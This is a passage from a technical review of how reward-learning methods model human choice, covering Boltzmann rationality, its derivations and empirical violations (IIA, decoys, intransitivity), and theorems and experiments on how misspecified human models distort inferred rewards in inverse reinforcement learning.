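The data came from an experiment on democratic deliberation in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. Nasipuri and colleagues sampled 500 questions at a time, represented each of the 2,000 statements by a 768-number embedding, and counted how many preferences the linear part of each reward reversed.

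| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed | All preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Smallest adjustments | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| With penalty for errors in w | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

Based on the percentages, about a quarter of the preferences were unanimous, or roughly 760 per sample. Bradley–Terry reversed about 17 of these, and the penalized version reversed about three. So violations are uncommon, but they occur even when nobody has arranged the responses to produce them. The penalized version is also linear and avoided about four-fifths of the violations, so most came from the fitting method and not from the limits of linear rewards. It is unclear whether they arose the way the theorem describes, because nobody checked whether each person's own ranking was linear.

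The gap is much larger for preferences held by a majority but not by everyone, but this is weaker evidence of a fault. The majority in a group of five may be only three people, and Bradley–Terry fits a compromise between everyone's preferences, while the new method is designed to follow the majority.

Nasipuri and colleagues also counted violations on the same comparisons they used for fitting. With 768 weights, a program can fit many preferences that are little help in predicting preferences about new statements, so the experiment doesn't show which reward would better predict people's opinions of responses they haven't yet compared.

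## What Boltzmann rationality assumes about people

A program that measures all the right features and learns from only one person can still infer the wrong reward if its model of how that person chooses is wrong. The usual model is Boltzmann rationality, and researchers have derived its exponential formula from several different sets of assumptions about people.

### Where the exponential comes from

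In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what other options are available. If someone picks coffee twice as often as tea, they will still do so when juice is available. Choice theorists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). It implies that each option o has a positive strength v(o), and that people choose it with probability v(o) / Σ v(o′), where the sum runs over all the available options.

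IIA alone doesn't connect strength to reward. An argument that goes back to Luce, and that Pitis (2026) sets out in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, makes the connection by assuming that the odds depend only on the difference between the two rewards. Let ψ(d) be the odds when the rewards differ by d. With three options, the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c must equal the odds of a over c, so

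ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂).

The only increasing functions with this property are ψ(d) = exp(βd) with β above 0, which gives the Boltzmann formula.

Economists, most famously Daniel McFadden, start instead from a person who always picks the option that looks best but misjudges each option's reward by a random error ε(o). The person therefore picks the option with the highest r(o) + ε(o). Suppose the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which the probability of an error below x is exp(−e^(−βx)). The highest r(o) + ε(o) then follows a Gumbel distribution too, and the Boltzmann formula gives the exact probability that option o looks best. Pitis cites a converse result by the psychologist John Yellott that, with at least three options and independent errors from a single distribution, choices satisfy IIA only if that distribution is Gumbel.

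Jeon and colleagues derive the formula from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. They suppose that the person's average reward falls short of the best available by some amount ε. Many patterns of choice have the same average, so they select the one with maximum entropy, which is the most evenly spread and adds the least further information. Maximising −Σ p ln p with the average fixed gives

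ln p(o) = β r(o) + constant,

which is the Boltzmann formula again. A smaller shortfall means a larger β. For the three coffee-cup paths, with rewards of −4, −3 and −4, an average shortfall of 0.42 corresponds to β = 1. Choosing at random gives a shortfall of 0.67, and β = 0.

A modeller who knows only the average can use maximum entropy to choose a distribution, so this derivation isn't evidence that people spread their choices in this way. Boltzmann rationality also differs from Simon's idea, in which a person accepts any option above a threshold. That person has no reason to favour the best acceptable option and never picks an unacceptable one, whereas a Boltzmann-rational person favours the best option and occasionally picks a terrible one.

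Pitis asks how an artificial agent should choose, and adds the condition that the probability of choosing an option may depend only on how much value the agent would lose if that option were removed from the set. Together with IIA and the requirement that better options are more likely to be chosen and never make a set worse, this condition implies the Boltzmann formula and gives the whole set a value of (1/β) ln Σ exp(β r). With β = 1, a set of two equally good options is worth ln 2 (about 0.69) more than either option alone, which Pitis interprets as the value of being able to choose. Pitis acknowledges that the added condition is strong. The result concerns the design of agents, so it gives no reason to expect people to follow the formula.

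### Two options do not force a logistic curve

Most preference data consist of comparisons between two options, where IIA imposes no constraint because there is no third option to add or remove. Pitis points out that any increasing function of the reward difference satisfies IIA, so IIA doesn't imply the logistic curve that developers use in RLHF.

Maximum entropy alone doesn't imply a logistic choice curve. With two options, the average shortfall in reward relative to the better option already determines the choice probabilities, and any probability between 50% and 100% of choosing the better option matches some β. The curve is logistic only if β is the same for every pair.

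The exact curve often makes little difference. If the errors followed a normal distribution instead of a Gumbel one, and both models gave a 73% chance of choosing the better option for a reward difference of 1, then for a difference of 2 the normal model would give 89% and the logistic model 88%. The choice of curve matters more when mistakes are rare. For a difference of 5, the normal model predicts a mistake about once in 1,000 choices and the logistic model about once in 150, so a surprising answer would change a program's reward estimate more under the normal model.

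### Predictions that people could contradict

Boltzmann rationality predicts that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If someone picks x over y 73% of the time, the odds are 2.7 to 1. If they also pick y over z 73% of the time, the odds of picking x over z must be 2.7 × 2.7, or 7.3 to 1, so they should pick x 88% of the time. An experimenter can check this without knowing anyone's reward.

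In the formula, the probability of a mistake also depends only on the difference in reward, no matter how hard the options are to compare. In the coffee-cup example, path B is one unit better than both A and C. Choosing between B and C takes almost no thought, because both avoid the laptop and C is longer. Choosing between B and A requires weighing A's shorter path against its risk to the laptop. At β = 1, the formula gives a 27% chance of a mistake in both cases.

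If the person actually picks B over C 95% of the time, the fitted weights are −2.9 for length and −3.9 for the laptop. The robot will then take a detour of at most 1.3 units to avoid the laptop, although the person would accept up to 2.

Boltzmann rationality also assumes that mistakes have no systematic direction. The best option is always the most likely choice, so asking the same question enough times reveals it. The formula cannot represent a person who consistently overrates small risks or prefers whichever option is on the left.

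Finally, an observer can infer only the product of β and the reward's scale from someone's choices. Pitis applies this to RLHF, where developers usually train a language model to earn a high reward while penalising it for departing from its original behaviour. Doubling both the reward and the penalty doesn't change which behaviour is best, so developers only need to tune the ratio between them.

### Perfect evaluation with noise added

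For demonstrations with many steps, researchers often apply the formula to each action, replacing the reward with the action's long-run value, calculated as if the person will act optimally afterwards. This assumes that the demonstrator knows the exact consequences of every action and makes only random mistakes in choosing between them, which isn't true of a person with limited time or foresight.

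Suppose a chess player can take a bishop, worth 3 points, but will lose a queen, worth 9, a few moves later. A quiet move gains and loses nothing. The long-run values are −6 and 0, so at β = 1 a Boltzmann-rational player takes the bishop about 1 time in 400. A player who can't see that far ahead compares +3 with 0 and takes it 95% of the time at the same β. A program that assumes the player knows the long-run values would probably infer that this player doesn't mind losing the queen.

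People who are still learning what they like raise a similar problem. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that Boltzmann rationality does not model learning or exploration. They keep the formula but replace the true values with the person's estimates, which improve over time. They prove that an observer can then estimate each option's value from how often the person has chosen it.

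They also studied a learner, assuming only that its average loss from suboptimal choices shrinks to zero. An observer can still find the best option, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much better it is than the others. Inferring the strength of a preference therefore depends heavily on what the observer assumes about mistakes.

### The red bus and the blue bus

The economist Gerard Debreu raised the best-known objection to IIA in 1960. In the popular version, a commuter likes driving and taking a red bus equally, and does each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its colour. One would expect the commuter to keep driving half the time and split the other half between the buses. But IIA requires the odds between the car and the red bus to stay even. Since the commuter likes the blue bus just as much, each option gets a third of the trips, and the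 share taken by bus rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

The derivation from Gumbel errors helps explain this result. Each bus gets an independent error, so the commuter has two separate chances to overrate a bus. In reality, someone who overrates the red bus would overrate the blue one too.

Pitis gives an example in which a language model chooses among 11 equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. Under the Boltzmann formula, the model picks one of the paraphrases 91% of the time.

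McFadden's nested logit model deals with duplicates by grouping similar options, but someone has to decide which options belong together. In the bus example, the commuter first chooses between car and bus, then between colours. The buses' combined share is 2ᵏ / (1 + 2ᵏ), where k ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how distinct the buses are to the commuter. At k = 0, the commuter treats the buses as one option, and their share is 1/2. At k = 1, the buses are as distinct from each other as they are from the car, and their share is 2/3. Pitis knows of no work that has developed RLHF with nested logit.

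In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested a commercial AI model that assigns a probability to each option on a list. They added a paraphrase of the strongest wrong answer. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the correct answer's probability would have fallen from 0.66 to about 0.49, but it fell only to 0.64. The paraphrase took most of its share from the answer it copied, just as the blue bus should take most of its riders from the red bus. The experiment included no human choices, but it shows how far off IIA's prediction can be when a list includes a near-duplicate.

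### Robot paths are full of near-duplicates

Duplicates matter less when a person compares two paths, because the choice set contains only those two, but in a demonstration the formula's denominator covers every path the person could have taken. A robot arm can move in infinitely many ways, most of them almost identical to many others. Open space contains many more similar paths than a narrow gap between two obstacles, so the formula gives open space a higher probability even if the rewards are equal.

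The probabilities also depend on how the designer describes the paths. Pitis notes that extending the formula to continuous actions requires a reference measure, which sets how much weight each region of actions gets. For example, spacing paths evenly by speed gives different probabilities from spacing them evenly by the logarithm of speed.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) proposed a correction in *LESS is More*. Their model, LESS, divides each path's usual weight by the number of similar paths, counting closer ones more heavily:

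p(ξ) ∝ exp(r(ξ)) / ∫ s(φ(ξ), φ(ξ′)) dξ′.

Here β is part of the reward, and the similarity s falls from its maximum towards zero as the features of the two paths become more different. If one path goes left around an obstacle and three nearly identical ones go right, each path on the right gets about a third of its usual weight. The left path then has a probability of about 1/2, compared with 1/4 under the Boltzmann formula.

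A bandwidth σ sets how close two paths must be to count as similar. Bobu and colleagues choose the value that makes a sample of paths most probable under the resulting density estimate. Taken literally, their formula always gives a bandwidth of zero, because it counts each path as similar to itself. Leaving each path out of its own estimate is the standard way to avoid this.

They tested LESS on 77 people recruited online. In the control group, 47.5% chose a path to the left of an obstacle over its mirror image on the right. The other group had two more paths on the right, with the same length and number of turns. Given the control result, the Boltzmann formula predicts that 23% of this group will go left, and LESS predicts 47.5%. Of the 37 people in the group, 15 (41%) went left. This was significantly different from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction (p = 0.4).

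The evidence against Boltzmann rationality is weaker than this suggests. The test treated the control group's 47.5% as exact, although it came from only 40 people. Allowing for chance in both groups raises the p-value for the Boltzmann prediction to about 0.08.

Each participant also saw only one set of paths, so the study measured what share of the group went each way. Suppose 47.5% of people strongly prefer going left and the rest strongly prefer going right. Each of them could be Boltzmann-rational with a high β, and adding paths on the right would still hardly change how many go left.

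Bobu and colleagues then tested how the choice of model affects learning by simulating 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, in a grid where the robot had to learn whether to stay near two objects. The robot inferred the reward better when it used whichever model the simulated person followed, LESS or the Boltzmann formula. LESS kept its advantage when the simulated person judged similarity partly by two features the robot didn't have.

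The difference comes from how many similar paths surround a demonstration. Many similar paths enlarge the Boltzmann denominator, so the robot learns too little from the demonstration, and it learns too much when there are few. One simulated person gave some demonstrations in a crowded region and others in a sparse one. The Boltzmann learner gave almost no weight to the crowded ones and assigned high probability to the correct reward, while LESS split the probability between two candidates. The Boltzmann learner's result was luck, since it would have assigned the same high probability to the wrong reward if the sparse demonstrations had pointed to it.

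Real robots can only sample the possible paths, so the result may depend on which paths they draw. Bobu and colleagues had twelve people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, then repeated the inference with ten different samples of each size. When the robot learned to avoid a laptop from one demonstration, LESS was more consistent than the Boltzmann model with samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths, and equally consistent with 300 or 1,000. When the robot used all twelve demonstrations at once, LESS was less consistent at the smallest sample size. The researchers suggest that the Boltzmann model was more consistent there because a few demonstrations in sparse regions dominated its result every time. They couldn't tell which model was more accurate, because nobody knew the participants' true rewards.

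### Decoys

Adding some options to a choice set has the opposite effect from adding a duplicate. Path C is a decoy for path B because it is longer than B and no safer. C is harder to compare with A, which is shorter but crosses the laptop. In experiments with options arranged like this, adding the decoy tends to make people favour the option that clearly beats it. Psychologists call this the attraction effect.

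Under IIA, the odds of B over A stay at 2.7 to 1 whether or not C is available, but an attraction effect raises them. If the effect also raises the probability of choosing B above 73%, it contradicts every model in which people pick the option with the highest reward and rewards vary randomly, whatever their distribution. In those models, adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen.

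LESS makes the wrong prediction here too. C resembles B more than it resembles A, so LESS reduces B's weight and lowers the odds of choosing B over A.

Experimenters have found attraction effects in people choosing between political candidates and between rectangles of different sizes, and in birds and bees. The effect is weaker when the options differ more in expected value or when people get fuller descriptions of them. People also show a compromise effect, in which adding an extreme option makes the option that is now in the middle more popular.

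*Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) reviewed several decades of research on such violations and concluded that many of them are connected and follow systematic principles, so treating them as random noise would miss those principles. Psychologists have tried to explain several of these effects together. For example, *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* (Noguchi and Stewart, 2018) models people as gradually gathering evidence about the options before choosing.

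### Preferences that go in a circle

Decoys require at least three options, but choices between two can also contradict the Boltzmann formula. Under the formula, if someone usually picks x over y and y over z, then x has the highest reward and z the lowest, so they also usually pick x over z. Usually picking z over x would complete a cycle, which is impossible in any model where one fixed reward determines which option a person usually chooses.

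In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky claimed to have found predictable cycles in people's choices. Participants chose between two gambles at a time from a set of five, labelled a to e. Each step from a to e raised the chance of winning by 1/24 and slightly reduced the prize. In a later version with updated prizes, gamble a offered a 7/24 chance of $28.00 and gamble e an 11/24 chance of $22.40. Someone who ignores small differences in probability will prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, because the first gamble in each pair has the larger prize. But they may prefer e to a, because the difference in probability is then large enough to matter. Tversky screened 18 students, invited back eight who seemed prone to this pattern, and showed them each pair 20 times. Five of the eight had significant cycles by Tversky's test.

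Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) disputed this conclusion in *Transitivity of Preferences*. They describe an academic who meets a student three times a week and always chooses the meeting place closest to that day's class. Over many weeks, the academic picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. The totals form a cycle, although the academic has a consistent ranking every day.

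Their alternative model lets a person's ranking change from one occasion to the next but requires every ranking to be transitive. For any three options, this implies

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

The academic's choices give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is just within the limit. Regenwetter and colleagues found that only one of Tversky's eight participants significantly exceeded it. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened people, using Tversky's gambles and two new sets. One person significantly exceeded the limit in both sets with cash prizes, and nobody did in the set with prizes such as coffees and film rentals.

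Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2020) defended Tversky in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*. They assumed that each person's preferences stay fixed while their choices vary at random. In their model, people compare the gambles' prizes and probabilities separately, and the resulting preferences can be either transitive or intransitive. Across Tversky's study and six replications, an intransitive version of the model fitted best for about a third of participants. Transitive models also fitted well for about a third of those people, leaving fairly clear evidence of intransitivity for roughly one participant in five.

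The number of people classified as intransitive depends heavily on the method. Ranyard and colleagues classified four of Regenwetter's 18 participants as intransitive on the updated version of Tversky's gambles, while only one had significantly exceeded Regenwetter's limit. They also classified 14 of the 30 participants in another study as intransitive, while Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on that study, had found strong evidence for only seven. Tversky designed the gambles to produce cycles, so these figures probably overstate how often cycles occur in ordinary choices.

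Even if Regenwetter and colleagues are right about transitivity, their explanation doesn't make the academic's choices fit Boltzmann rationality with a fixed reward. Under that model, odds of 2 to 1 for the alumni centre over the library and for the library over the coffee shop imply odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, for the alumni centre over the coffee shop. The academic picks the alumni centre over the coffee shop only a third of the time. A program that fitted one reward to these choices would give all three places the same value and model the academic as choosing at random. With a feature for the distance from that day's class, it could predict every choice.

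## How far a wrong human model distorts the reward

Every human model is wrong in some respects, so a designer needs to know whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong reward or a badly wrong one. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that misspecification may be manageable if small errors in the model cause only small errors in the reward, but insurmountable in practice if they cause large ones. Researchers have studied the question with simulations and theorems, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how they measure reward error and which rewards they allow.

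### Biases as changes to one equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated biased people, because an experimenter can't choose which biases a real person has or check an inferred reward against the true one. An unbiased person in their simulations plans with the Bellman equation,

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)).

Here V(s) is the highest total reward the person can expect from state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to state s′, and γ discounts later rewards. Each bias changes one part of the equation.

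| Part changed | Replacement | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Average weighted by exp(β × value) | Random mistakes |
| Probabilities P | Pⁿ, rescaled to add to one | Illusion of control, if n is above 1 |
| Probabilities P | P × exp(ω × value), rescaled | Optimism, or pessimism if ω is negative |
| Reward r | Logarithm of its size, with losses multiplied by c | Loss aversion |
| Sum of present and future reward | Larger of the present reward and a weighted average of present and future | Attention to the most intense moment |
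| Discounting | Smaller γ, a limit of h steps, or hyperbolic discounting | Short-sightedness |

Chan and colleagues generated 20 random decision problems, each with 10 states and two actions. Three of the states had rewards, each with four possible values, so the robot had 64 candidate rewards. The robot watched demonstrations of up to 30 steps and updated its belief with Bayes' rule, using the correct model of the person's bias. The researchers scored the belief by its log loss, which is −ln of the probability it assigns to the true reward. Lower is better, and a robot that learns nothing scores ln 64, or 4.16.

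Every kind of bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the robot learned more than from a perfectly rational person, whom the researchers had expected to be the best teacher. With the longest demonstrations, the robot learned most from an optimist with ω = 3.16. It learned second most from a person with n = 0.1, who underestimates their control by treating likely and unlikely outcomes as almost equally probable. The comparison is somewhat biased in favor of these people, because the researchers picked the best strength of each bias after seeing the results, and extreme strengths often made learning worse. But they found a similar pattern in a small gridworld with icy squares, holes and two rewards.

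### The myopic driver

Their driving example shows how a bias can help. A driver wants to move into the right lane, where there are two slower cars, while keeping to a target speed. The robot knows everything about the driver's reward except the weight on speed, which could be any of four equally likely values.

A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars whatever weight they put on speed, so the robot learns almost nothing about that weight by watching. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead also merges if speed matters little to them. If it matters a lot, they go off the road to overtake the car in front, because they don't look far enough ahead to see that merging is better.

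| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 |

The robot's log loss starts at ln 4, or 1.386. It falls by almost exactly the amount expected from sorting the four weights by the behaviour they produce. That amount is ln 2, or 0.693, if two weights lead to overtaking and two to merging, and 0.562 if only one leads to overtaking.

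Random mistakes can also help, as Barnett and colleagues found with their noisier teachers. Chan and colleagues prove an extreme version of this. If one action is worth θ and the other is worth 0, a rational person takes the first for any positive θ, but a Boltzmann-rational person takes it with a probability that differs for every θ, so a robot that knows β and observes this probability exactly can identify θ.

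These gains depend on an accurate human model. In the driving experiment, the robot was given the number of steps ahead that the driver planned. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act myopically when teaching a robot, but they didn't test this with people. A robot would also have to use such demonstrations only to infer the reward, since copying them would make it drive off the road.

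### Worse than learning nothing

The robot then treated every biased person as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. This damaged its reward inference far more than the biases had when the robot modelled them correctly. In some cases the robot would have done better to ignore the demonstrations and keep its prior.

In one gridworld example, a person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because a distant one is more than four steps away. The robot mistakes this for a preference and overestimates the nearby reward.

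A wrong human model can make the robot's belief worse than its prior. Suppose the distant reward is worth 4 and the nearby one 1, and the robot considers only one other candidate, which swaps these values. With equal prior probabilities, the robot's log loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If it assumes β = 1 and ignores discounting, it expects a person with the true reward to choose the nearby square only 4.7% of the time, compared with 95.3% under the other candidate. One trip to the nearby square therefore cuts the probability of the true reward to 4.7% and raises the log loss to 3.05. After three trips the log loss is 9. A robot that accounted for the person's short horizon would expect the same trip under both candidates, so its log loss would stay at 0.69.

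An approximate model of the bias often recovered much of the loss. In many cases, a robot that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still learned much more than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. A robot that confused two types of short-sightedness, assuming a small γ when the person planned a fixed number of steps ahead or the reverse, also did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

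### Two theorems about small errors

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how the error in the inferred reward changes as the human model gets closer to the truth. They infer the reward parameters θ̃ that make the demonstrations most probable under an assumed policy, while the person follows a different policy with true parameters θ*. They measure the reward error by the squared distance ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² and the human model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average amount by which the true policy's log-probability for the person's actions exceeds the assumed policy's. The KL divergence is zero only if the two policies match.

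Theorem 2 shows that a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model, any dataset and any ε above zero, there is a possible person whose policy is within ε of the model in every state and for every reward, and whose most probable actions are exactly the ones in the dataset, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

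The proof constructs this person by changing the assumed policy only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions. Suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and their reward favours numbers near 0 if θ is near 0 and numbers near 1 if θ is near 1. Their true θ is near 0, but they are strangely attracted to numbers extremely close to 1, which multiplies the probability density there by a billion. The dataset contains only their choice of 1, so the program wrongly infers that θ is near 1.

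If the interval is 10⁻¹⁵ wide, the person picks a number inside it less than once in a million choices, so their policy is almost identical to the assumed one. The density is highest inside the interval, so the recorded choice is "most probable" in the theorem's sense, but a real dataset would almost never contain it. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed this example adversarially and that the data needn't be typical of the person's choices.

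For the good news, Theorem 3, they assume that policies are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. This means that if one plots the log-probability of any action against θ, the curve bends downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. It has at most one peak, so the same action can't be strong evidence for two very different values of θ. Then

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D is the KL divergence at the true reward, averaged over the states the person visits. Halving the error in the human model halves the bound.

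With unlimited data, the bound follows from comparing the average log-probability of the person's choices under the assumed model at θ̃ and at θ*. The fitted θ̃ maximizes this average, so the average at θ* is lower by at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖². D measures how far the average at θ* falls below the average under the person's true choice probabilities. No θ can give the model a higher average than those true probabilities, so the drop from θ̃ to θ* is at most D.

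This shorter argument requires only that the assumed model be strongly log-concave. Hong and colleagues also assume that the person's true policy is strongly log-concave, and one step of their proof treats an average over the person's actual choices as a KL divergence when it isn't one. The shorter argument avoids that step and shows that the failure in Theorem 2 can't persist with unlimited data if the assumed model is strongly log-concave.

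### How much the linear bound promises

The bound is useful only if c isn't too small. Suppose each comparison depends on a single weight w between −5 and 5, with a feature difference of 1 and β = 1. The logistic curve is nearly flat at the ends of this range, so c is only 0.0066 and the squared error could be as much as 300 times D.

With two or more weights, no single comparison satisfies the condition. If the person compares A with B, increasing both weights by the same amount doesn't change the predicted answer, so the log-probability has no curvature in that direction. The short proof requires curvature only on average over the data, so a varied set of comparisons can still be enough.

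Demonstrations can also violate the condition because the same action can be best for both low and high values of θ, but not for those in between. Hong and colleagues give an example on a 3 × 3 grid, where the value of moving up is the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Moving up is the best action only when θ is at most 4 or at least 6.

They also bound D for particular biases. If the person discounts by γ* and the program assumes γ̃, then with |A| actions and rewards of at most R in size,

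D ≤ 2|A|R × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)).

For five actions, rewards of at most 1, a true discount factor of 0.98 and an assumed one of 0.99, the formula gives 500, while a model that chose uniformly among the five actions would have a divergence of at most ln 5, or about 1.6. The formula shows that the error must eventually shrink as the discount factors get closer, but it guarantees little at realistic values.

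### Gridworlds and a lunar lander

The experiments were more encouraging than these bounds. Hong and colleagues first used three 8 × 4 gridworlds in which a person could walk past lava to a goal or stop at a nearer waypoint worth less. The program had to infer how much the goal was worth. The simulated people either underestimated a 30% chance of slipping or discounted the future too heavily. In both cases, the error in the inferred reward was small when the assumed policy diverged only slightly from the true one.

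The same result held in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft on a pad. The unknown part of the reward was the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines pushed, and others were still learning the game.

For the human test, the researchers trained a policy to imitate pooled games from ten people. People often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers then mixed this human policy with a near-optimal one to create increasingly accurate human models. The error in the inferred position fell as the human policy's share rose.

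This is evidence that realistic mistakes needn't resemble the adversarial ones in Theorem 2. However, every experiment inferred a single number, which leaves little room for one part of a reward to compensate for another. Mixing in the true policy also guarantees that each change makes the model more accurate, whereas a psychologist who adds one bias to a model may make it less accurate by leaving out another bias that offsets the first.

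### Which errors Boltzmann rationality tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) studied which errors in the human model are harmless given unlimited data. Suppose a program assumes the person follows model f, but the person actually follows model g. The program finds a reward R₁ that produces the observed behaviour under f, while the person's true reward R₂ produced it under g. The assumed model is robust to this error if R₁ and R₂ are always equivalent, which can mean either that they have the same optimal policies or that they rank all policies in the same order. Robustness also requires that f lead to an equivalent reward when the person does follow f, and that f be able to explain any behaviour g produces.

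A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality can still find the optimal policies when the assumption is wrong, as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often. With the three coffee-cup paths, a Boltzmann-rational person at β = 1 demonstrates A, B and C about 21%, 58% and 21% of the time. Suppose someone with the same reward instead demonstrates them 40%, 50% and 10% of the time. The robot will conclude that A is better than C, when they are equally good, but it will still rank B first.

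If the robot has to rank all policies correctly, a wrong β is the only safe error in a Boltzmann-rational model of the human. The ranking also depends on how often the human makes each suboptimal choice, and any other distortion of those frequencies can change it.

A model that assumes strict optimality treats every action the person takes as one of the best, so someone who demonstrates B nineteen times out of twenty and A once must value A and B equally. The inference depends only on which actions the person takes, not on how often, so any change in that set also changes which actions the robot considers best. This is a good argument for Boltzmann rationality over the strict optimality model it replaced, even though people don't follow the exponential formula.

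However, the person's most frequent action must be the best one in the long run, given the right discount factor and the right probabilities for each action's outcomes. Neither model is robust to an error in the discount factor or the probabilities, and almost no other natural model is either. Skalse and Abate noted that this result required exact equivalence, and expected nearly correct discount factors to give nearly correct rewards.

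### Small errors that reverse a reward

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that this expectation is wrong in the worst case. The paper also criticised the distance that Hong and colleagues used. In the coffee-cup example, that distance is about 20 between the weights (−1, −2) and (−10, −20), which rank all paths in the same order, but only 0.045 between (−0.01, −0.02) and (0.01, 0.02), which rank them in opposite orders.

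Skalse and Abate measure how much two rewards differ with a distance called STARC. To compute it, they remove the parts of each reward that can't affect how policies rank, rescale what is left to a common size and measure the remaining difference. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. A small STARC distance limits the share of the achievable reward that a robot can lose by pursuing the wrong reward.

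A small error in the human model can make the robot infer the opposite of the true reward. At β = 1, a person with weights (−0.01, −0.02) picks B over A 50.25% of the time, and a person with the opposite weights picks it 49.75% of the time. The robot can therefore mistake one for the other if the model's predicted choice rate is off by half a percentage point. Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen under any human model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward.

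The weights on length and the laptop can become tiny even if rewards must have a fixed size. Suppose the designer adds a feature that equals 1 for every path. This feature doesn't affect any choice, but its weight can make up nearly all of the fixed size, leaving little for the other two.

A wrong discount factor can do similar damage, however small the error. Skalse and Abate give an example with three states, in which a person can go from the first state to the last directly or through the middle one. If the program assumes γ = 0.99, it can add 990 to the reward for entering the middle state and subtract 1,000 from the reward for leaving it without changing the behaviour it predicts, because 0.99 × 1,000 = 990. If the true discount factor is 0.98, however, these changes add 990 − 980 = 10 to the value of the indirect route, which may be enough to make the wrong route look best. With larger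 numbers, the same construction works for any two different discount factors.

An error about where actions lead has a similar effect. Suppose a person moves on a slippery grid, where trying to go right takes them right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages to 1. If the leftward moves have the opposite values and moving straight up or down is worth nothing, the two rewards produce identical behaviour on this grid. On a grid with no slipping, the best move is right under the first reward and left under the second.

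Skalse and Abate conclude that IRL is highly sensitive to misspecification. They prove that an error of any size in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can put the inferred reward at a STARC distance of at least 0.5 from the true reward, which is as bad as inferring an unrelated reward.

### Why the verdicts differ

These results are consistent with the linear bound because the examples violate its assumptions. In the discounting example, replacing 990 and 1,000 with any two numbers in the same ratio doesn't change the predicted behaviour. The log-probability of every action therefore stays constant as the two numbers are scaled together, so c is zero and the bound is infinite. Hong and colleagues assume that a unique reward fits the data best, but Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real cases and that nobody has shown when strong log-concavity holds.

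The two groups also allow different rewards. Hong and colleagues inferred one number at a time, and Chan and colleagues chose from 64 candidates, so their programs couldn't add 990 in one place and subtract 1,000 in another. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward in their main results, and a model fails their test if there is a single bad pair. They acknowledge that restricting the rewards could remove the bad pairs, as long as the true reward remains in the set.

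A short list of features is one such restriction. If no combination of the features can shift reward between steps in this way, a small error in the discount factor should have a limited effect. A designer can check for the danger by testing whether any large change in the weights leaves the predicted behaviour almost unchanged. A neural network that can reward each step separately allows many more changes of this kind. The optimistic results are therefore a better guide to tasks with a few well-chosen features, and the pessimistic ones to flexible rewards. However, a short list may leave out a feature the person cares about.

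The size of the error also depends on the distance used to measure it. When a robot reverses the weights (−0.01, −0.02) and picks A over B, the person loses only 0.01 units of reward. The error is tiny by Hong and colleagues' measure but as large as possible by STARC, because the robot is doing the opposite of what the person wants. The better measure depends on whether the person's preferences are really so weak. We can't tell from choices alone, because someone who picks B 50.25% of the time may hardly care, or may care a great deal and choose very unreliably. In the second case, the reversal harms the person much more, so STARC is the safer measure when β is unknown.

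However, a worst-case theorem doesn't show how often the worst case occurs. Adding 990 and subtracting 1,000 requires rewards far larger than most people would consider plausible. If the program can change each reward by at most 1, the same error in the discount factor shifts the value of the indirect route by at most about 0.01. A sensible prior over rewards would therefore prevent many of these failures, but not when the person's real preferences are very weak.

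### Getting β wrong with little data

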